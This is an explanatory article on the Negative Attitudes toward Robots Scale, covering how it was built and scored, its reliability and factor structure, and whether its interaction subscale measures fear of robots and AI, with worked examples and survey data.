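# Fear of interacting with robots and AI: the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale and public acceptance

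## Fear, attitudes and how questionnaires measure them

The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) is a questionnaire of 14 statements about robots, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Tatsuya Nomura of Ryukoku University and colleagues in Japan published it in the mid-2000s, when robots that could talk and gesture were beginning to move from factories into offices, homes and schools. Six of the statements concern interacting with a robot, and researchers often use the answers to those six as a measure of fear. More recently, some have replaced the word "robot" with "artificial intelligence" to study why people hesitate to use AI.

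One of the six statements reads, "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot." People can give the same answer for different reasons. A woman who circles 4 may remember being nervous around a robot, but more likely she has never stood in front of one and is guessing how she would feel. She may be picturing a welding arm and reasonably thinking that it could hit her. Or she may dislike robots and agree with anything unfavourable about them, or be nervous around most unfamiliar things. People may also interpret the word "robot" differently. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave the NARS to 467 people from seven countries. About half belonged to online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and presumably had something like it in mind. The other half had no indication of what sort of robot the statements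 meant.

### Attitude, anxiety, worry and acceptance

The scale is named for attitudes, but its readers often speak of fear. In *Exploratory Investigation into Influence of Negative Attitudes toward Robots on Human-Robot Interaction*, Nomura, Kanda and colleagues (2006) adopt a definition of an attitude as a fairly lasting readiness to behave or react in a certain way toward a person, object, institution or issue. Attitudes come from culture, family and personal experience, so they can change, though usually not from one hour to the next. In *A Systematic Review of Attitudes, Anxiety, Acceptance, and Trust Towards Social Robots*, Naneva, Sarda Gou and colleagues (2020) divide attitudes into thoughts, feelings and behaviour. These can conflict, so someone may think robots are worthwhile and still feel uneasy at the idea of talking to one.

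Anxiety is an emotion, and psychologists distinguish two kinds. State anxiety is what a person feels at a given moment, and it changes with the situation. Trait anxiety is a person's lasting tendency to feel anxious. A usually calm person in a dentist's waiting room may have high state anxiety but low trait anxiety. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire, measures each with twenty items.

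Nomura's group wrote a separate questionnaire, the Robot Anxiety Scale, which suggests that they distinguished anxiety from negative attitudes. Naneva and colleagues cite an experiment that offers some support for this distinction, in which people's anxiety changed after they interacted with a robot while their attitudes did not. The Nomura group's definition of robot anxiety, which HRI Scale Database's *Robot Anxiety Scale (RAS)* (2024) reproduces, covers anxiety or fear "preventing individuals from interaction" with robots that can communicate. If anxiety counts only when it keeps people away from robots, then a finding that anxious people avoid robots is partly true by definition.

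In the context of the NARS, fear of interaction is unease about dealing with a robot or an AI system oneself. Societal worry is concern about what such systems do to jobs, children, human control or society at large. The two are easy to confuse because people express both as negative remarks about AI.

Fear of interacting with AI and worry about its effects on society can occur separately. A translator might talk to a chatbot all day, about her work and about what to cook, and feel at ease with it. She might also want AI tightly regulated and chatbots kept away from children, and expect her trade to disappear within ten years. Her brother might have no views on AI policy and expect the technology to do a lot of good, but get flustered when a machine answers him aloud and pass the phone to somebody else. A pollster who asked about regulation would count her as wary but miss his discomfort.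 An employer who put a voice assistant on every desk would have trouble only with him.

Willingness to work with AI, actual use and public acceptance also need to be distinguished. Willingness to work with AI is a person's stated readiness to use it in their job or to treat it as a co-worker. Actual use can differ from willingness, since people use tools they dislike when the job requires it, and fail to use tools they approve of. Research on robots generally equates acceptance with an intention to use them, and sometimes with actual use. Public acceptance is a broader term for how far a population approves of, tolerates or uses a technology, and a person can do any one of these without the others. The translator, for example, uses AI heavily but doesn't approve of it much. Naneva and colleagues say that attitudes do not consistently predict behaviour, although researchers think they influence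 intentions.

### Two older kinds of fear

The paper that introduced the NARS named two existing psychological concepts, computer anxiety and communication apprehension, as components of negative attitudes toward robots, in a passage quoted in HRI Scale Database's *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale* (2024). The choice makes sense for a talking robot, which is both a computer and something like a conversation partner.

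Computer anxiety is a tendency to feel uneasy, apprehensive or fearful about using computers now or in the future. It became a concern when computers arrived in ordinary offices. By 1982 the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation was advertising "long lasting relief" from it, and a year later a training journal published an article on treating it. *Computer anxiety* (Powell, 2013) reviewed 276 articles from the 1990s and 2000s. Of the 89 that looked at experience, about four in five found that people who had used computers more were less anxious about them. Anxious people also tended to have worse attitudes toward computers. Both state and trait anxiety usually went with computer anxiety, so the questionnaires probably picked up some general nervousness. Around half of the 35 articles on performance found no link with computer anxiety, and results on people's intention to use computers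 were also mixed.

Bartneck and colleagues, who include Nomura, point out that computer anxiety includes anxiety about the social influence of computers. A clerk who dreads using a keyboard could count as computer-anxious, but so could one who types calmly and thinks computers are ruining the country. Computer anxiety, the model for robot attitudes, therefore already mixed fear of interaction with worry about society.

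Communication apprehension comes from the study of how people talk to one another. The communication scholar James McCroskey defined it in 1977 as the level of fear or anxiety that a person associates with real or expected communication with others. The usual measure is McCroskey's *Personal Report of Communication Apprehension (PRCA-24)* (1982), whose 24 statements cover group discussions, meetings, conversations and speeches. Communication apprehension is narrower than computer anxiety because it doesn't include opinions about society, such as the belief that meetings are bad for it. This makes it closer to what researchers mean when they call the NARS interaction statements a measure of fear. However, it concerns situations that nearly everyone has been in, so most people know from experience whether, for example, speaking up in a meeting makes them tense.

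### Scores and correlations

Both the PRCA-24 and the NARS are rating scales, in which people rate how much they agree with each statement and researchers add up the ratings. A subscale is a group of statements within the questionnaire that gets its own total. McCroskey's subscale for group discussions has six statements, three of them tense ("I am tense and nervous while participating in group discussions") and three calm. Researchers start from 18, add the ratings for the tense statements and subtract those for the calm ones. Subtracting the calm ratings is a form of reverse scoring, which makes a higher total mean more apprehension for both kinds of statement. Someone who gives 4 to each tense statement and 2 to each calm one gets 18 + 12 − 6 = 24, on a range from 6 to 30. The average among more than 40,000 American college students was 15.4, and McCroskey counts anything above 20 as high.

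People can get the same total from very different answers. On a six-statement subscale without reversed items, someone who marks "undecided" six times scores 18, the same as someone who strongly agrees with three statements and strongly disagrees with the other three.

Most of the evidence on fear and AI consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores move together. Here are five invented people with their fear scores and their willingness to work with AI, rated from 1 to 5:

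| Person | Fear of interaction | Willingness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 2 |
| D | 14 | 4 |
| E | 16 | 1 |

The average fear score is 12 and the average willingness score is 3. Multiplying each person's distance from the average fear score by their distance from the average willingness score, then adding the results, gives −10. The sums of the squared distances, 40 and 10, measure how spread out the two sets of scores are. Dividing −10 by the square root of 40 × 10, which is 20, gives a correlation of −0.5. More fearful people in this group tend to be less willing, though there are obvious exceptions, such as D.

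The square of the correlation, here 0.25, measures how much knowing people's fear improves guesses about their willingness. Without any information about each person, the best guess is the average, 3, and the squared errors add up to 10. With the fear scores and the best straight line through the data, the total falls to 7.5. This reduction of a quarter is why statisticians say that fear "explains" 25 percent of the variation in willingness, but the word implies nothing about causes. Perhaps fear puts people off AI, or people who avoid AI stay afraid of it, or a generally nervous temperament causes both the fear and the avoidance. Squaring also makes modest correlations much smaller, so an *r* of −0.3 corresponds to 9 percent of the variation.

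### Reliability, factors and validity

Researchers need to know whether a score is more than noise before they correlate it with anything. Reliability, as papers on the NARS usually report it, is how consistently the statements of a scale vary together. The common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which usually runs from 0 to 1. *We Can Do Better*, a primer for people who build attitude scales, explains alpha with the example of a six-statement scale split into two halves of three. There are ten ways to split it, each split gives an estimate of how well the halves agree, and alpha is the average of the ten estimates.

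An alpha between 0.7 and 0.8 is usually considered acceptable, and one between 0.8 and 0.9 good (*Family Functioning Assessment Instruments in Adults with a Non-Psychiatric Chronic Disease*). In classical test theory, an alpha of 0.80 implies that roughly 20 percent of the variation in people's total scores is random error. Alpha doesn't need to be squared to get this figure, because reliability is already a ratio of variances. The guide *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* does square it, and so gives 36 percent.

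A scale can have an acceptable alpha without measuring a single thing, because alpha rises with the number of statements, whatever they are about. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats an old demonstration of this with a scale that mixes three unrelated topics. With six statements, its alpha is very low, at 0.28. With 18 statements of the same quality, alpha rises to 0.64, slightly short of acceptable, although the scale still mixes the same three topics.

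Researchers usually use factor analysis to find out which statements in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Suppose 300 people rate six statements, three about feeling nervous when they talk to, touch or operate a robot and three about how robots will affect jobs, children and human control. Answers within each group of three correlate at about 0.6, and answers across the groups at about 0.1. Factor analysis looks for a smaller number of underlying sources, called factors, that could have produced these correlations, and here it would find two. It also gives each statement a loading on each factor, a number for how closely the statement follows that factor. Researchers can let the data determine the grouping, which is called exploratory analysis, or choose a grouping beforehand and check how well it fits the data, which is called confirmatory analysis.

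The names of the factors come from a researcher's reading of the statements, not from the mathematics. A researcher may label the statements about talking, touching and operating "fear", but "dislike" or "never having met a robot" might fit the same numbers.

Whether a subscale's name is accurate depends on its validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers intend. No single figure can establish validity. If a subscale measures fear of interaction, its scores should correlate well, say at 0.6, with how nervous people report being when a robot is in front of them (convergent validity). They should correlate much less, say at 0.2, with worry about jobs (discriminant validity). They should also help predict behaviour, such as how long someone hesitates before speaking to a robot (predictive validity). If the correlation with worry about jobs were also 0.6, the subscale might be measuring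 a general dislike of robots that affects every answer.

The PRCA-24 shows why this work should not be skipped. American studies reported alphas between 0.80 and 0.95, and researchers began using the scale in other countries largely because of such figures. In *A multi-national validity analysis of the Personal Report of Communication Apprehension (PRCA-24)*, Croucher, Kelly and colleagues (2019) ran confirmatory factor analyses on 12 samples from 11 countries, with 2,979 people in total. None of the samples, including the American students, met all four of their minimum standards for fit. An earlier Japanese study had also failed to reproduce the four expected factors intact. A newer scale about robots is likely to have similar problems.

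### An argument in five premises

Researchers who use the NARS interaction statements to explain why people are reluctant about AI depend on a longer argument than a single correlation can carry. Its premises are these:

1. The six statements measure fear of dealing with robots.
2. They still measure that fear in other languages, and after researchers change "robot" to "AI".
3. This fear is different from other worries about AI, such as worry about jobs or human control.
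4. It makes people less willing to work with AI.
5. It accounts for the public's reluctance about AI.

Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) studied fear, attitude and use together in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*. They described the Polish version of the interaction statements as a measure of fear of interacting with robots, and reworded it for AI. They dropped the statement about standing in front of a robot because it made little sense for software. They predicted that students who were more anxious about interacting with AI would have a worse attitude toward it as a co-worker, and that students with a worse attitude would use it less.

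Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. A translated or reworded scale needs measurement invariance, which means that it works the same way in two groups, so that a score of 18 stands for as much fear in Warsaw as in Osaka. The word "makes" in the fourth premise is a causal claim, so testing it requires experiments, or at least studies that follow the same people over time. The fifth premise could fail even if the other four held. In a town of 100 people, for example, 50 might be reluctant about AI and 10 afraid of interacting with it. If all 10 are among the reluctant, fear strongly influences those who have it, but the other 40 are reluctant for some other reason.

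An error early in the chain also changes what the later findings mean. If the six statements mostly measure dislike, even a strong correlation between the scores and unwillingness to work with AI would show only that people who dislike AI are less willing to work with it.

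## How the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale was built and is scored

Nomura's group set out to measure the attitudes and emotions that might keep people from dealing with talking robots. They presented early results in a 2004 robotics conference paper, *Psychology in human-robot communication*, and published the full scale in 2006.

### From candidate sentences to 14 statements

The group started with a pilot survey in which people gave their opinions of robots in their own words. In *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a review of 27 questionnaires about robots, Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues report that the survey yielded 13 usable sentences and that the group took another 20 from two older anxiety questionnaires. After discussions with experts, the group pretested the candidate sentences.

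In the pretest, 263 Japanese university students rated the candidate statements. After a factor analysis, 14 statements remained, in three groups. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue at George Mason University, checks robot questionnaires against a list of good practice. According to its entry, the 2006 paper gives neither a rule for removing statements nor a full list of the candidates, so it is hard to tell why the others were dropped. The paper also lacks a complete set of factor loadings. According to Vagnetti and colleagues, the exploratory analysis found four factors, although the scale has only three subscales. There may also have been an intermediate version, because the Japanese instructions in Bartneck's *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (NARS) Translations* mention 18 statements, but only 14 follow.

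Because of these gaps, nobody outside the group can repeat the selection or check whether a slightly stricter cutoff would have removed some of the statements that now look out of place. The sample was also a little small, with about eight students per candidate statement, while the database's checklist sets a minimum of ten.

The researchers then gave the 14 statements to a second sample of 240 students and ran a confirmatory analysis, because a grouping found in one set of answers will fit those answers partly by chance. The table compares the results with those for the Robot Anxiety Scale, the same researchers' other questionnaire, and with common rules of thumb.

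| Measure of fit | NARS | Robot Anxiety Scale | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFI | 0.900 | 0.949 | at least 0.90 |
| AGFI | 0.856 | 0.917 | at least 0.90, sometimes 0.85 |
| RMSEA | 0.080 | 0.066 | at most 0.08, or 0.06 for a good fit |

All three figures measure how well the three-group model reproduces the way the students' answers varied together. The goodness-of-fit index (GFI) is roughly the share of that pattern that the model recovers, with 1 as a perfect score. A model can always recover more by estimating more quantities, so the adjusted index (AGFI) is reduced for each quantity estimated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, also adjusted for the model's complexity, with 0 as a perfect score. The NARS is at or near the lenient limit on all three. Its three groups describe the answers tolerably, but a different grouping could fit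 as well or better, and researchers in other countries have since proposed alternatives.

Cronbach's alpha was 0.775 for the interaction subscale, 0.782 for the social-influence subscale and 0.648 for the emotion subscale. By the usual standard the first two are acceptable and the third is not. However, the emotion subscale has only three statements, and alpha rises with length. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates what alpha would be if a scale were *k* times as long, with added statements of the same quality:

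new alpha = *k* × alpha / (1 + (*k* − 1) × alpha)

Doubling the emotion subscale to six statements would raise its reliability from 0.648 to about 0.79 (2 × 0.648 / 1.648), slightly higher than that of the interaction subscale, which already has six. The emotion statements are therefore consistent enough with each other, but there are too few of them.

Nomura's group also had people fill in the scale twice to see whether their scores would be similar. The correlations were 0.706 for the interaction subscale and 0.740 for the social-influence subscale, but only 0.538 for the emotion subscale. The last figure is low for an attitude, which the group defines as fairly lasting. The emotion subscale is short, which probably explains some of this. People may also have no settled view on whether they could befriend a robot with feelings, because they have never met one.

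### What the statements are about

In four of the six statements in the interaction subscale, the respondent imagines having a job that requires using robots, operating one in front of other people, standing in front of one, or talking with one ("I would feel paranoid talking with a robot"). Because these statements mention unease, nervousness and paranoia, many readers take the subscale for a measure of fear, although its makers said that this first scale did not measure anxiety.

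The other two fit less well. One reads, "The word 'robot' means nothing to me." An English speaker could agree with it out of ignorance or indifference, whereas the Japanese original is closer to giving up at the mere mention of robots. The other says that the respondent would hate the idea of robots or artificial intelligences making judgements about things. A calm, well-informed person might hold that opinion without being anywhere near a machine, perhaps about a court or a hospital, so it seems to fit better with worries about society. It is also the only one of the 14 statements that mentions artificial intelligence. The HRI Scale Database misprints "hate the idea" as "have the idea", which removes the attitude from the statement.

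These two statements can change a score substantially. Someone who strongly agrees with both and strongly disagrees with the four statements about situations gets 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 points, slightly more than the average Japanese student scored, despite reporting no nervousness around robots.

Three of the five social-influence statements are about society or people's dependence on machines: that something bad might happen if people rely on robots too much, that robots would be a bad influence on children, and that robots will dominate society. The other two are about what robots might become. One is that something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings, and the other is "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions." The last statement seems to belong in the emotion subscale, and it describes the respondent's own feeling rather than an effect on society.

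The emotion subscale consists of three favourable statements: that the respondent would feel relaxed talking with robots, could make friends with robots that had emotions, and feels comforted by being with such robots. Only the last two refer to robots' emotions. The first is almost the opposite of the statement about feeling paranoid while talking with a robot, which is in a different subscale.

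The direction of the wording may be part of the reason. The three statements in the emotion subscale are the only favourable ones in the questionnaire. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which makes answers to statements worded in the same direction vary together whatever their subject. Factor analysis cannot separate this habit from a shared attitude, so the emotion statements could group together partly because they are all about robots' emotions and partly because they are all favourable. The same habit would raise scores on the other two subscales together, since all 11 of their statements are negative.

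### Scoring

On all three subscales, a higher score means a more negative attitude. For the three favourable statements, the scorer subtracts the rating from 6, so strong agreement scores 1 and strong disagreement scores 5. The interaction subscale runs from 6 to 30, the social-influence subscale from 5 to 25 and the emotion subscale from 3 to 15. Someone who marks "undecided" throughout scores 18, 15 and 9 respectively.

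Here are the answers of an invented student, Kenji:

| Subscale | Statement, in short | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Uneasy about a job that required using robots | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | The word "robot" means nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | Nervous operating a robot in front of others | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | Hates the idea of robots or AI making judgements | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | Very nervous just standing in front of a robot | 1 | 1 |
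| Interaction | Paranoid when talking with a robot | 2 | 2 |
| Social influence | Uneasy if robots really had emotions | 4 | 4 |
| Social influence | Something bad might happen if robots became living beings | 4 | 4 |
| Social influence | Something bad might happen if he depends on robots too much | 5 | 5 |
| Social influence | Concerned about a bad influence on children | 3 | 3 |
| Social influence | Robots will dominate society | 2 | 2 |
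| Emotion | Relaxed talking with robots | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Emotion | Could befriend robots that had emotions | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Emotion | Comforted by robots that have emotions | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

Kenji scores 14 on interaction, 18 on social influence and 10 on emotion. Compared with the midpoints, he is fairly relaxed about dealing with robots, somewhat worried about their effect on society, and slightly cool toward robots with feelings. More than half of his interaction points come from two statements, one about mach	judgement and one about operating a robot while others watch, so he may well be shy of being watched rather than of the robot.

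Some researchers add all 14 answers into a single total, from 14 to 70. Kenji's total is 42, the same as if he had marked "undecided" every time, even though he has clear views that cancel out in the sum.

People with opposite attitudes can also get the same total. Suppose the translator who chats with AI all day and her brother who hands the phone to someone else feel the same way about robots as they do about AI. She might score 8 on interaction and 24 on social influence, while he scores 24 and 8. If both score 10 on emotion, they each total 42, so you couldn't tell from the totals which of them would struggle to work next to a robot.

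Survey data suggest that such mixed profiles are not rare. Among 371 Japanese students, Nomura and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between the interaction and social-influence subscales, which means the two share 16 percent of their variation. The correlation between the interaction and emotion subscales was only 0.13, or under 2 percent shared variation. Because the subscales are so weakly correlated, a study that reports only a total score loses most of the questionnaire's information about fear.

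### What Japanese students scored

The 371 came from a larger survey that Nomura and colleagues ran between November 2005 and March 2006. They handed out the Japanese NARS during lectures at universities and training schools, and 400 students with an average age of 21 took part. In most groups the average interaction score was between 12 and 15. Across the whole sample, the average works out to about 13.3, or 2.2 per statement, which is close to plain disagreement. A separate group of 38 students, who filled in the scale shortly before meeting a robot in an experiment, also averaged about 13.

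Most of these students, then, did not report being afraid of dealing with robots. Among students who pictured a human-sized humanoid robot, the men averaged 12.5 and the women 13.7, with standard deviations a little under 4. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 7 percent of the men and 13 percent of the women would have scored above the midpoint of 18. Nobody has established a score above which a person counts as fearful. When a study reports that people with "high" interaction scores behave differently, "high" may mean 16 or 17, which is still closer to disagreement than agreement with the scale's negative statements.

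The same students were more negative on the other two subscales, averaging about 16.1 for social influence and 9.8 for emotion, each slightly above its midpoint. Although the scale was built around talking robots and the sample was young and fairly relaxed, worry about what robots might do or become was more common than unease about dealing with one.

The survey also provides a second set of alphas, from the 374 students who answered every statement: 0.756 for interaction, 0.647 for social influence and 0.735 for emotion. The interaction subscale barely changed, making it the steadiest of the three in the group's own data. The other two reversed their order, and this time the social-influence subscale fell below the usual minimum.

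It still measures one person's attitude only roughly. The typical error in an individual's score is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of 1 minus alpha, here about 4 × √0.244, or 2 points. Kenji scored 14, but he could easily have scored 12 or 16 if he had answered similar statements on another day. Such errors largely cancel out when researchers average over a few hundred people, so a 2-point gap is worth taking seriously between two large groups but not between two colleagues.

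### Which robot people had in mind

None of the 14 statements describes the robot, so respondents have to imagine one. Nomura and colleagues suspected that the imagined robot affects the answers more directly than culture or experience does. They asked the students to pick from a list the type of robot they had imagined and what it did. The table shows the choices of the 391 students who named a type, with the average interaction scores of men and women.

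| Robot the student pictured | Share of students | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized humanoid | 50% | 12.5 | 13.7 |
| Small humanoid | 19% | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Big active robot | 16% | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Animal-type robot | 7% | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Stationary machine, robot arm or other | 9% | 9.9 | 12.5 |

About seven in ten students thought of a humanoid of some size. Only seven of 391 thought of a robot arm, although factory arms were the robots that existed in large numbers. Those who chose "other" tended to name famous robots such as Asimo, Honda's walking humanoid, or Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese comics and television. So most of the answers concern machines the students knew mainly from the media.

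Students who pictured a small humanoid or a big active robot scored significantly higher on the interaction subscale than those in the last row. For men, the gap between big active robots and the last row was 3.7 points, nearly one standard deviation. Nomura and colleagues think that unfamiliar kinds of robot and robots associated with fighting make people more negative. More than a third of those who imagined a big active robot assigned it guard duty or battle. On the emotion subscale, small humanoids again drew more negative answers than human-sized humanoids or animal-type robots.

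Social-influence scores depended on the robot's job but not on its type. Students who imagined robots working in dangerous or inaccessible places, such as space or the deep sea, averaged 16.8 (men) and 18.4 (women). Those who imagined a companion or playmate averaged 14.3 and 15.4. The researchers suggest that the danger of the work influenced people's view of the robots.

These differences are real but small. The test statistics that Nomura and colleagues report imply that the type of robot a student imagined accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in interaction scores, about as much as gender does. However, the categories were crude enough to hide some of the effect. Of the 196 students who pictured a human-sized humanoid, 53 imagined it doing housework and 19 imagined it guarding or fighting.

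The survey also cannot establish that picturing a big active robot makes anybody uneasy, because the students chose which robots to picture. A person who already dislikes robots may be quicker to think of one built for battle. Randomly assigning pictures of robots before handing out the questionnaire would have shown whether the kind of robot pictured affects people's attitudes.

Either way, comparisons between groups become harder to interpret. If people in one country grow up with robot heroes on television and people in another mostly see robot arms in news reports about factories, their average scores could differ by a point or two even if both groups would feel the same in front of any given machine. Nomura and colleagues similarly conclude that a culture's scores may change over time if its usual picture of a robot changes. Scores from 2006 are therefore a poor baseline for judging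 whether people have become more or less afraid.

### How reviewers rate the scale

The NARS became popular long before anyone outside the group that developed it had examined it closely. When *Questionnaires to Measure Acceptability of Social Robots* (Krägeloh, Bharatharaj and colleagues, 2019) compared six questionnaires, the NARS had 146 citations and the next most cited had 51. This popularity makes it easy to compare new results with old ones, but it is weak evidence of the scale's quality.

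The HRI Scale Database gives the NARS 69 percent because the 2006 paper meets 9 of the 13 points on its checklist. Three of the four failures concern the undocumented selection of statements, and the fourth is the size of the pretest. The Attitudes Towards Robots Measure, a newer questionnaire, gets 77 percent in the database's *Attitudes Towards Robots Measure (ARM)* (2025), which is one point more on the checklist. The NARS is ordinary by this standard. However, the checklist mostly covers whether a paper reports the right steps, so a paper can earn a point for reporting an alpha or a validity test whatever the result was.

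Vagnetti and colleagues took the results into account and were harsher. They pooled the original paper with four later studies of the scale and rated each of its properties separately:

| Property | Rating | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity (whether the statements cover the right things) | Insufficient | Low |
| Structural validity (whether the subscales fit the data) | Insufficient | High |
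| Internal consistency (alpha) | Sufficient | High |
| Cross-cultural validity | Insufficient | Very low |
| Reliability over time | Inconsistent | Low |
| Construct validity (whether scores relate to other measures as expected) | Inconsistent | High |

The rating for structure is the most damaging because it rests on good evidence. The reviewers call the fit in the original paper good, but their rating probably differs because it covers all five studies, some of which found two groups of statements while others found three. An RMSEA of 0.080 is also acceptable under a lenient standard but not under a strict one.

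Vagnetti and colleagues rated a questionnaire's content as insufficient whenever its developers had not examined whether the statements were relevant, complete and easy to understand. An insufficient rating therefore reflects missing work more than a proven fault. Most questionnaires in the field have the same gap, and only four of the 27 received a clearly sufficient rating for content. One of the four was the Robot Anxiety Scale, so Nomura's group did better with this later scale than with the NARS. The NARS is ahead of most of the others on reliability over time simply because it was one of only four tested for this.

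The two reviews disagree about whether the final statements capture what the developers meant by negative attitudes toward robots. HRI Scale Database accepts that they do, while Vagnetti and colleagues found too little evidence for it. The database's conclusion is easy to reach because the developers' definition is broad. One of its two components, computer anxiety, includes any apprehension that arises when people merely "think about the meaning of computers". Almost any unfavourable statement about robots fits this definition, including the one about machines making judgements, though that statement would not fit a definition of fear.

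## Does the interaction subscale measure fear?

Nomura's group originally wanted to measure fear. In 2003 they set out to build a scale for anxiety toward robots, and a conference paper by Nomura and Takayuki Kanda from that year has "robot anxiety" in its title. In a footnote to a later paper, they explain that their analysis of the answers showed the scale measured negative attitudes instead. A year after starting, Nomura, Kanda and colleagues (2004) were working on two scales, one for negative attitudes and one for anxiety.

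This history is a reason to doubt that the interaction subscale measures fear, but it isn't conclusive, because what a scale measures depends on why people answer as they do, and its developers can misjudge that. Better evidence comes from the wording of the six statements, their correlations with anxiety questionnaires, and the behaviour of people who fill in the scale and then meet a robot.

### The Robot Anxiety Scale

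The group published a separate questionnaire for fear, the Robot Anxiety Scale, in 2006. Much like the NARS, it grew out of research on anxiety about new technology and on communication apprehension (Erebak and Turgut, 2019, *Adaptation of the Robot Anxiety Scale into Turkish*). Its 11 statements fall into three parts. The examples in the table come from *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021).

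| Part | Statements | An example of what people may be anxious about |
|---|---|---|
| Communication capability | 3 | Whether the robot will understand difficult topics |
| Behavioural characteristics | 4 | What kinds of movements the robot will make |
| Discourse | 4 | How to respond when the robot talks to them |

This scale differs from the NARS mainly in its answer options, which run from 1 ("I do not feel anxiety at all") to 6 ("I feel anxiety very strongly"). A calm person who thinks machines shouldn't judge people can strongly agree with a NARS statement but would have no anxiety to report on this scale. The definition that the HRI Scale Database quotes is also narrower than the one behind the NARS because it covers only emotions.

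Even so, the newer scale does not measure only fear. Someone who doubts that a robot can follow a difficult conversation may have a low opinion of robots rather than be afraid of them. Hoffmann and Krämer gave the scale to 48 students in German and had them rate their agreement from 1 to 5, which brings back some of the ambiguity of the NARS. The students averaged 3.4 for communication capability and 3.2 for discourse, but only 2.5 for behaviour. They were apparently more concerned about an awkward conversation than about what the robot might do.

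Erebak and Turgut found the same three parts in responses from 304 students in Istanbul, with an alpha of 0.89 for the whole scale. They also found a correlation of 0.03 between the scale and a questionnaire on trust in automation, which they took as evidence that anxiety is distinct from trust. However, they had expected either a negative correlation or none, so only a positive one could have been evidence against the scale.

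The word "anxiety" in a scale's name doesn't reliably show that the scale measures fear of interacting with robots either. The Attitudes Towards Robots Measure, a 2023 questionnaire that Nomura helped write, has a part called "Prior Anxiety". As listed in the HRI Scale Database, one of its statements expresses a fear that humanoid robots will make people lose their sense of what being human means, and another expresses a fear that people will have less to do with one another. These are worries about society, and a person could have them without ever feeling nervous near a robot.

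### What the six statements ask

Four of the six interaction statements describe nervousness that the respondent expects to feel. The statement about the word "robot" expresses something like helplessness, at least in Japanese, and the one about machines making judgements expresses disapproval. The four nervousness statements account for 16 of the 24 points by which scores can vary, so two thirds of the possible range concerns something resembling fear.

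These four are not equally good measures of fear, though. Only the statement about standing in front of a robot leaves the robot as the sole reason for being nervous. Nervousness about operating one "in front of other people" may be shyness about being watched, as in Kenji's case. Unease about a job that requires using robots could come from doubts about one's skills or job security. To an English speaker, feeling "paranoid" while talking with a robot suggests suspicion more than fright, perhaps suspicion that the robot is recording the conversation.

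Some evidence supports setting the disapproval statement apart. In *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues analysed answers from 28 people at a British university and found that this statement grouped with those about depending on robots and robots' influence on children.

All four nervousness statements are also predictions ("I would feel..."), so the subscale might accurately measure how nervous people expect to be but poorly predict how nervous they become. To find out, researchers have to compare the answers with the anxiety people report during an interaction, or with how they behave around the robot.

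### Correlations with anxiety

If the interaction subscale measures fear, its scores should rise with scores on anxiety questionnaires, and more clearly than scores on the other two NARS subscales do. Nomura and colleagues checked this in two settings. In December 2005, 38 students filled in the NARS and the state half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory shortly before they met a robot. In the classroom survey of 400 students, the group used both halves of the inventory and the six PRCA-24 statements about two-person conversations. The table shows the correlations.

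| Anxiety measure | Students | Interaction | Social influence | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State anxiety, before meeting a robot | 38 | 0.67 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| State anxiety, in the classroom | 355 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Trait anxiety, in the classroom | 356 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Communication apprehension, in the classroom | 338 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

In the first three rows, anxiety correlates more strongly with the interaction subscale than with the other two. This is the best evidence that the interaction subscale measures something closer to fear than the others do. If the NARS only measured a general dislike of robots, the correlations should be about the same in all three columns.

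The correlation of 0.67 with state anxiety before the meeting is very high. Measurement error limits how strongly a scale can correlate with anything, and with the alpha of 0.756 from the classroom survey, the highest correlation one could expect from the interaction subscale is about 0.87, the square root of alpha. The difference between 0.67 and 0.26 is too large to be due to chance in the small group. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is about 0.45 to 0.82 for the 38 students and 0.16 to 0.35 for the classroom.

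One explanation is that the subscale measures a fear people feel only when a robot is nearby. In a lecture hall with no dog in it, a person who is afraid of dogs is no tenser than anyone else, so scores on a questionnaire about dogs should be only weakly related to state anxiety. The relationship should be strong in a waiting room with a dog behind the door. The average scores fit this account. The 38 students' average interaction score was practically the same as the classroom's, so the coming encounter did not make the group more negative, but it may have made those who were already negative anxious.

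However, the causation could run the other way. Some students may have been tense because they had volunteered for an unfamiliar experiment and were about to be filmed, and this could have made them more likely to agree with statements such as "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot". The students filled in the two questionnaires one after the other, and the inventory measures how anxious people are but not what they are anxious about.

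Nomura and colleagues conclude that attitudes toward robots change with the situation, but they cannot tell from their data whether the robot brought out a fear or the students' mood affected their answers. They could have tested this by having some students wait to meet a human stranger instead. They could also have given the NARS a week earlier and measured how much each student's anxiety rose when the robot was next door.

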